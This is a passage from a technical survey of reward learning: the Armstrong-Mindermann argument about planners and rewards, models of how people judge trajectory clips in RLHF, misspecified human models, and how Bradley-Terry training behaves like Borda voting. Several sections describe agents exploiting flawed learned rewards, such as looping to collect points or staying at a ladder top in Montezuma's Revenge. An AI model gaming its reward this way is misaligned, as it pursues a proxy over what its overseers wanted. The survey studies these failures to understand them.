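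The bound therefore assumes that the mirror image is a possible reward and that the observations are the same under both rewards. It does not imply that the mirror image is likely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for large sets of candidate rewards. That theorem relies on the fact that no policy can be optimal for both a typical reward and its inverse. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought that transferring the theorem from corrupted rewards to planners had taken little work, and urged the authors to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity.

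### Why simplicity favours degenerate pairs

No-free-lunch theorems usually no longer apply once a learner has reason to consider some hypotheses more probable than others, and the simplest explanation of real people's behavior might be the correct one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A thousand repetitions of "tea" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, whereas a thousand random drinks orders need a program that lists them all. A prior based on this measure typically gives an object of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the probability. This prior is an idealisation and differs from the simplicity bias of real neural networks.

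To see why the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, suppose the shortest program for a person's entire policy is a million bits long. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible pair into a program for that policy. If the instruction takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because a shorter pair plus the instruction would produce the policy in fewer than a million bits.

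A pair can also be built from the policy. The indifferent pair needs only the million-bit program, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. If the additions take 50 bits, the pair is at most 1,000,050 bits long, within 100 bits of the lower bound. The greedy pair is nearly as short. Its reward runs the policy and checks whether the action matches, and its planner loops over the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

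Minus signs also cause trouble for a sensible pair. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so every explanation of a person has a twin, under which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. The twin costs only the two negations, however complex the original is.

Small differences in length matter under a 2^−K prior. If the negations add 20 bits to the twin, the original is about a million times as probable, so explanations of what Armstrong and Mindermann call "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. But the original's advantage may come from the programming language rather than the person. In a language whose built-in search operation finds the minimum, a planner that minimises its input is shorter than one that maximises it, and the reversed reward is more probable under the prior.

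### The unproved step

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but a sensible pair might be close to it too. Suppose the shortest program for the person's behaviour runs their real planner on their real reward. The real pair might then take 999,990 bits, while the indifferent pair, which has to contain the same program, takes 1,000,050. A 2^−K prior would make the real pair 2^60 (about a billion billion) times as probable as the indifferent one, so Occam's razor would succeed.

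Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that any reasonable pair (one compatible with human judgments about rationality) is well above the minimum. They state this as an informal conjecture and offer three arguments for it.

One argument for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such effect. But behaviour is intricate too, so this does not show that the pair is more complex than the behaviour, which the conjecture requires.

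A better argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that behaviour lacks. It determines how far each of the person's choices falls short of their own best option. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, this shortfall is always zero. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives the example of someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Suppose the person bids $5. They may value the chocolate at $5, or they may value it at $3 and bid $2 too much because of an appealing description. The bid is the sum of the preference and the bias, so it doesn't determine either one.

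People also disagree about where to draw that line. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, on a puzzle about choosing between gambles called the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of someone's biases therefore depends partly on who is judging.

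People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate preferences from biases. This is only weak evidence that no simple way exists, since nobody has searched through all short programs.

Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A "law" that lists every event fits all observations, just as a planner that lists every action does, yet physicists still expect to find simple laws. This comparison weakens the arguments from intricacy and from past failure. It is less effective against the argument from missing information, because a physicist mainly wants predictions, whereas a learner that knows the whole policy can already predict perfectly and still has to identify the reward. The brain may not contain a separate reward that the rest of it works to maximise. If so, the shortest program for the person's behaviour would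 probably not be divided into planner and reward, and someone would have to add that division. We find this plausible, but it is a guess about brains.

The conclusion also depends on the programming language. A language can encode the reasonable pair as the single symbol "0", which makes that pair the simplest. Switching languages changes a pair's complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. The NeurIPS reviewer, commenting on an earlier version, noted that the number of pairs near the minimum complexity grows exponentially with the constant, so a large constant would make the result unimpressive. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

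### Other measures of simplicity

A prior could also penalise slow programs. This would not count against the indifferent pair, which is not slow. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner runs the whole policy once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward's source code can identify the policy inside it and run it only once.

A learner can still choose the greedy pair if only the planner's complexity is limited, or the zero reward if only the reward's complexity is limited. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still divide situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. These counterexamples rule out particular proposals, but they don't prove that every prior must fail. A prior concentrated on reasonable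 pairs would work, but whoever writes it must already know which pairs are reasonable.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

People's statements about what they want do not rule out the degenerate pairs, because the full policy already includes everything a person would say, and those pairs account for all of it. Suppose the soaked person remarks, "I should have taken my umbrella." The indifferent planner produces the remark regardless of the reward, and the greedy pair's reward gives a point for making it. To use the remark as evidence about the umbrella, the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own mistakes. That assumption is sensible, but the remark cannot establish it.

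Knowing how a person's brain works would help more than preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand is so strong that she can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half. Even then, we would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

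*Learning human preferences* develops this point by distinguishing three levels of knowledge: what an agent does, which mechanism produces it, and what each part of the mechanism means. A preference for simplicity works well for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but not for inferring what its parts mean. The simplest labelling may assign nearly the whole mechanism to "action selection" and leave "preferences" as a mere conduit, much like the indifferent planner. Additional assumptions can exclude this, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. A few such assumptions may be enough, unless preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for even many examples to separate.

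Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. Such assumptions concern the reward, the planner or both, and no observation of the person implies them. This resembles David Hume's argument that, without a further premise, statements about what is do not imply any statement about what ought to be. Here the person's behaviour is the "is", their reward is the "ought", and the further premise is an assumption about how the two are related.

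People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Designers could try to give a learner the same assumptions, but people's agreement does not prove that the assumptions are correct. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares such judgments with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

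*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises one attempt to build on this. The attempt starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgments that A is better than B within the mental model a person was using at the time. It then combines them into one utility function over possible histories of the world. The rules for combining them are also normative assumptions.

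### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner could infer with only mild assumptions. In their motivating example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes this to a taste for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

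The researchers simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner represented the planner with a neural network built to imitate a planning calculation, and assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. Since this assumption alone does not rule out the reversed twin, the researchers tried two additions. In one version, the learner received 7,000 grids with known rewards before inferring the rewards of 1,000 others. In the other, it had no known rewards, but its network started out imitating an optimal planner and then adjusted to the data.

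| How the learner got its planner | Share of possible reward earned, averaged over all demonstrators | Correct predictions of an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
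| Learned with the reward, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the optimal starting point, the learner predicted actions best but learned almost worthless rewards, so a developer who selected models by predictive accuracy would have chosen the worst one.

Learning the planner introduced errors because the neural network planned imperfectly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, against about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also did better for every biased demonstrator without noise. But for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it reached only 8.7%, while the learned planners reached about 91%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, developers need a compromise between flexible learning and known facts about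 human biases. The researchers could also check their results because they knew the true rewards in their simulations, which developers don't know in real applications.

### How accurate the bias model must be

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared correct and incorrect models of simulated people with known biases. They found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could produce worse reward estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

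Chan and colleagues found that some biases made people's rewards easier to infer when the learner modeled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a blind guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. The log loss fell to 0.690, roughly as if the learner had narrowed four candidates to two. The study also found that identifying the type of bias, without its exact strength, was in many cases enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

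*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but from whom the learner infers a badly wrong reward. The example is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

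They also prove a reassuring result for behaviour that responds smoothly to the reward. If θ* stands for the true reward's parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts from the true reward, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving this error halves the bound. The constant c is larger when behaviour is more sensitive to changes in the reward. The result requires strong log-concavity, which means roughly that if raising a reward parameter makes an option less attractive, raising it further cannot make the option more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. But in their experiments, including some with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause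 large errors in the reward.

Their theorem assumes that the data would identify the reward if the learner had the correct model, so it cannot help a learner choose between a planner and its negation. Suppose the tea drinker prefers coffee but perversely chooses tea. A learner that assumes a sensible planner would predict coffee from the true reward, so D would be large, and the bound would allow the inferred reward to be badly wrong.

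## Two readings of the same human comparison

Learning from comparisons requires a behavioural model as much as learning from demonstrations does. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, but it does not specify how the person scores a clip of behaviour. People might add up the reward in the clip, or they might judge how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. These two assumptions can give very different predictions for the same pair of clips. If a learner assumes the first and people do the second, the function it learns is not the reward people had in mind.

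### Partial return and regret

Suppose an agent is 5 steps from a goal, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

A clip's partial return is the sum of its rewards, which is −2 for both clips. A learner that assumes people compare partial returns therefore predicts a 50/50 split.

Regret also takes into account where the clip starts and ends. Let V*(s) be the best return available from state s, so that V* is −5 at the start. When actions have certain outcomes,

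regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

The first clip ends 3 steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Applying the logistic curve to the difference gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, that people prefer the clip moving towards the goal.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model. They noted that nearly all recent work, including work on language models, had assumed partial return.

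When luck affects the outcome, the regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has expected winnings of $1, and someone buys one and wins $100. The purchase has a partial return of 98, but its regret is still 1, because buying a ticket is a bad decision that loses $1 on average. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

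### Which model fits people better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Participants played several practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

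Each model's score is the average negative log probability it gave to preferences it had not been fitted to, so lower is better. A coin flip scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the recorded answer. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the agent's position more, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

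The researchers then trained a reward function under each assumption and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 or more preferences, both methods always produced near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret method did so more often. If anything, the setup favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help that method. Without that batch, the partial return method produced policies worse than random movement.

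The participants had learned the rules and the payoffs, but the researchers had made the best route hard to work out from most positions. People who don't understand a task well may be worse at recognising good decisions, and the regret model would then probably fit them less well.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that if people follow the regret model exactly, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The clips with the lowest regret are those in which every action is optimal, so the ranking of clips reveals the best actions in every state.

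Partial return lacks this guarantee. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers cannot show which action is better. Random errors would help, because their frequency depends on the size of the prize.

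Errors do not help determine the unknown constant. In the example with the goal, adding 2 to the reward for every step would not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it would change the reward for each step from −1 to 1, and the best policy would be to never reach the goal. This ambiguity is harmless when every course of action has the same length.

Under partial return, comparisons of single-step clips also leave the discount factor undetermined, because discounting does not affect the reward for a single step. The discount factor can still affect which policy is best.

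### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examine what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return. In both models, the score of a clip is a sum over its steps of some function g(s, a). Under partial return, g is the reward. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage,

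A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Training finds whichever g makes the recorded preferences most probable. If people judge by regret, it therefore finds an approximation of the advantage function, which developers then call a reward.

In the example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learned function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the agent loses one step by moving away and another by coming back. The clips then total 0 and −4, which gives the observed 98%.

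Optimising the learned advantage function is harmless if it is exact and the environment stays the same. Its highest value in every state is then zero, so the best possible total is also zero, and the agent achieves it by always taking an optimal action, whatever the discount factor. The exact advantage function is the true reward with potential shaping, using V* as the potential, so the agent gets immediate feedback on every move. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage function than on the true reward.

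A real learner only approximates the advantage, and the data do not determine what constant, if any, is added to every value. Suppose the learner adds 1.5, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The predicted preferences are unchanged, but the agent can now gain 1 point by stepping forward and back, and can repeat this forever instead of finishing. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent has the opposite bias and tries to end the task, even when it should keep going.

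Knox and colleagues compared this misuse with choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Choosing actions directly avoids the problem because adding a constant does not change which action is highest. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps, also helps. It pushes the highest value in each state towards zero but does not completely remove the bias.

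A change in the environment can cause failure even when the advantage function is exact. Suppose the goal can also be reached by a nine-step detour in the other direction, and someone blocks the direct route one step before the goal. Under the learned function, pushing against the barrier still gives a reward of 0, because that move used to be optimal. The detour gives a total reward of −4, because its first two steps used to lead away from the goal. The agent therefore pushes against the barrier forever. With the true reward of −1 per step, it would take the detour.

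Developers who fine-tune language models usually avoid these problems by treating each answer as a separate decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that this largely removes the difference between the two preference models. Whether the score is a reward or an advantage, the training code is the same and the goal is an answer with a high score. The difference matters again if developers want to add up scores over a whole conversation or score partial answers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it is likely to lead, which a sum of the rewards so far leaves out.

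### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related error that can do more damage. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. A learner that ignores her expectations about the future will attribute the health benefit to the vegetables themselves.

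Marklund and colleagues model a person who scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus V(end), the person's estimate of the reward that will follow. The learner wrongly assumes that the person uses partial return, which leaves out V(end), and it considers only rewards that depend on the state. They prove that if the data compare single steps from a shared starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

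In the goal example, a person who compares one step forward with one step back scores the step forward 2 points higher, whether they use regret or bootstrapped return. A learner whose rewards can depend on the action can explain this gap with the advantages 0 and −2. A learner whose rewards depend only on the state reached has to reward places near the goal, for example with 5 points minus the distance to the goal. The agent then earns 4 points each time it visits the square next to the goal, so if the task ends at the goal, it does better by staying nearby than by finishing. The same judgments can therefore lead to a harmless reward function or a harmful one, depending on which rewards the learner can consider.

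Mixing in even a small amount of value can be enough. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent waits in a common state until it gets a chance to move on, which happens with probability ε at each step. It then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there, it can stay indefinitely or continue to a goal with a reward of M and return to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a cycle earns 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, a reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value function has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any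 fixed share of value function, this happens once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The example has two features that they expect to cause problems elsewhere. The agent can visit the most rewarding state only rarely, and it can remain in a state that can lead to future reward but provides little itself. An exact advantage function would not have this effect, because it penalises every step of unnecessary waiting.

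Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This fits the explanation, but the learned reward was probably not an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorems also cover only the three-state example.

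### When the judge has false beliefs

One remedy is to learn the reward and the person's expectations separately. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) fit a reward function r and a value function V to the same comparisons, then discard V.

They argue that this is safer than assuming regret, because a regret-based learner has to assume that people understand the environment. Suppose a robot is trying to reach treasure on the right side of a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps around to the right may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A regret-based learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around will infer that the judge finds something on the left rewarding. The learner with a separate value function can attribute the preference to the judge's false expectation.

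Marklund and Van Roy summarise which combinations recover a suitable reward from unlimited data, assuming that the learner itself knows how the environment works:

| How people judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
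| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The extra flexibility requires more data. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It recovered the same reward from two simulated people with the same goal, even though only one of them believed the grid wrapped around. These simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with real judges. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, adds that people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent, in which case the learner has to infer what they are rewarding as well as how much.

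Developers can also choose comparisons for which the assumptions matter less. If both clips end in the same state, their expected futures are the same and cancel out. Marklund and Van Roy found that this made learning faster. If both clips also start in the same state and actions have deterministic outcomes, partial return and regret give identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories partly for this reason, though this makes it harder to tell which steps made one trajectory better.

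Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of getting people's preferences to fit a chosen model more closely: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. The first is only a proof of concept because it requires knowing the true reward, and changing the wording had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

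Researchers have not settled on one model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls both partial return and regret mainstream. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people imagine how a clip will continue but don't need to know the optimal policy.

### Which mistakes are tolerable

Every behavioural model will be wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* answers this for demonstrations, assuming unlimited data:

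| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimal | None | None |

A wrong β changed the inferred gap between the cyclist's two routes tenfold, but this only rescales the reward. If a cyclist instead chooses carefully at busy junctions and carelessly elsewhere, a learner that assumes a single β will still find the best policy but may rank the others incorrectly. With the short-sighted walker studied by Chan and colleagues, the learner is not guaranteed to find even the best policy, because the walker usually heads for the wrong reward.

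None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong the learned reward can be, using the same 0-to-1 distance between rewards as in their work on ambiguity, where 1 means opposite rankings. They prove that if actions affect what happens next, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor. The same limit applies to any error in the assumed effects of actions.

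This happens because potential shaping cancels exactly only at the person's own discount factor. As the earlier example with a potential of −50 showed, a difference of 0.01 can make a different action look best. Regret does not change under potential shaping either, so learning from regret-based comparisons carries the same risk.

Skalse and Abate also prove that people with almost opposite rewards can behave almost identically. Suppose one person's reward is 0.01 higher for tea than for coffee, another's is 0.01 higher for coffee, and both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Even 40,000 observations would leave a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. A slight bias towards the nearer cup could also reverse the inferred preference.

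This result seems to contradict the reassuring bound from Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure error differently. The tea drinker's and coffee drinker's rewards differ by only 0.02, so Hong and colleagues would count confusing them as a small error. Skalse and Abate ignore the scale of rewards and would count it as the largest possible error. For a single cup of tea, the first measure seems more sensible, since the wrong drink lowers either person's reward by only 0.01. The second is more informative if a system will optimise the learned reward strongly in new situations, where a reversed preference could have larger consequences. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify one reward, which Skalse and Abate say is untrue in most real applications.

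### What this means in practice

Like the results on ambiguity, these theorems describe the worst case, so they do not imply that a slightly wrong discount factor usually ruins a learned reward. A justified limit on the size of rewards may again help when the error is small.

A wrong discount factor may also do no harm if developers only want to reproduce the behaviour they observed. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.9 for a Boltzmann-rational person whose real discount factor is 0.95. The reward it finds will reproduce the person's choices when combined with 0.9, so planning with 0.9 in the same environment gives the person's most frequent actions, which are also the best ones. The reward becomes risky when developers treat it as a description of what the person wants and use it in other environments.

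Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so developers will rarely know the right value. They can repeat the inference with several plausible values and check whether the resulting policies agree in the intended setting. Disagreement shows where more evidence is needed, though policies that agree could still be wrong because all the versions may share another false assumption. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

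## When evaluators and the reward model have different information

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return are competing accounts of how a person scores a clip. Whichever one a learner uses, it usually also assumes that the reward model receives everything that influenced the person's judgment and that the person saw everything that happened. Both assumptions are often false. An annotator's income or instructions can affect a choice without appearing in the data, and an agent can do things that never appear on the annotator's screen. In either case, the learned reward may differ from what people want, even with unlimited comparisons.

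### Influences the reward model never receives

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is an imagined chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons gives this information a low score, although the information only slightly annoys the majority and may determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

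Suppose 80% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value, or expected utility, is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than B's. The comparisons don't record how much the 20% value B, because they would have made the same choice if they valued it at 0.1 instead of 10.

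Random errors helped the learner in earlier sections because their frequency depended on the size of the reward, but they don't help here. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, the majority chooses A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 58.5% of the pooled comparisons and still gets the higher reward. A population in which everyone values A 0.34 more than B would produce the same 58.5%, and for them A really is the better answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this problem arises whenever choice probability is not a linear function of the reward difference.

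With more than two options, the learned order follows a voting rule. Let p(a, b) be the proportion of comparisons in which annotators prefer a to b, pooled over all hidden contexts. The Borda count of option a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where the sum runs over all n options b, and a comparison of a with itself counts as a tie, worth 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training gives a a higher reward than b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

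The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward function that can give each option any score independently of the others. The proof considers what happens at the best fit, where changing one option's score r(a) can no longer improve the match with the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every option a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where σ is the logistic curve and both sums run over the other options. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each option, though not necessarily the right result for each pair. If we add the tie of 0.5 to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. This identity is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

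### Why the other responses matter

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the dataset contains only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Adding C changes the result:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (tie) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 (tie) | 1.0 | 0.633 |
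| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.300 |

The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model now predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer B to A. No annotator has changed their preference between A and B, and none ranks C first.

The result also depends on how often C is sampled. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any sampling distribution over responses, with the Borda count averaged over that distribution. If C makes up a share w of the sample, A's lead over B is 0.1 − 0.5w, so B overtakes A once w exceeds a fifth. Developers generally sample responses from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Any paraphrases of C then act as extra copies of it. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer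 then has to decide which responses count as close, which is another assumption that cannot be checked against the comparisons.

Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% who favour A falsely report the order A, C, B, the Borda count of B falls to 0.433 while A stays at 0.567, so A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits Borda voting's incentive to misreport.

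Real reward models also violate the assumption that every response can have its own score. Suppose a model can use only length, and every annotator ranks a 100-word answer first, a 10-word answer second and a 20-word answer third. Two of the three comparisons favour a much longer answer, so the best fit rewards length. It therefore scores the 20-word answer above the 10-word one, although every annotator preferred the 10-word answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Luise Ge and others proved such failures for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, under a broad family of training losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, so these failures come from the restriction on the reward function.

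### The case for and against Borda count

Borda count tends to select compromises. In the three-answer example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of annotators put A last. A system that has to give everyone the same answer might reasonably choose B. Borda count also agrees with expected utility when the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option, as it might if annotators were just tired or distracted.

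Borda count depends on how each person ranks an option among the alternatives, not on how strongly the person feels. It therefore fails the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. We think the choice between these risks depends on the application. Advice on financial aid should probably give weight to intense need, while a chatbot's tone on a divisive topic probably should not depend on who is angriest. Critics of Borda count also say that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

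Other voting rules remove some of these problems. Many developers replace split votes with the majority's verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, so A wins the three-answer example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that selects a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in a head-to-head vote. If one response beats every rival, as A does in the example, it gets all the probability. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rule divides the probability among all three. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by training a policy against rival policies, without a reward function.

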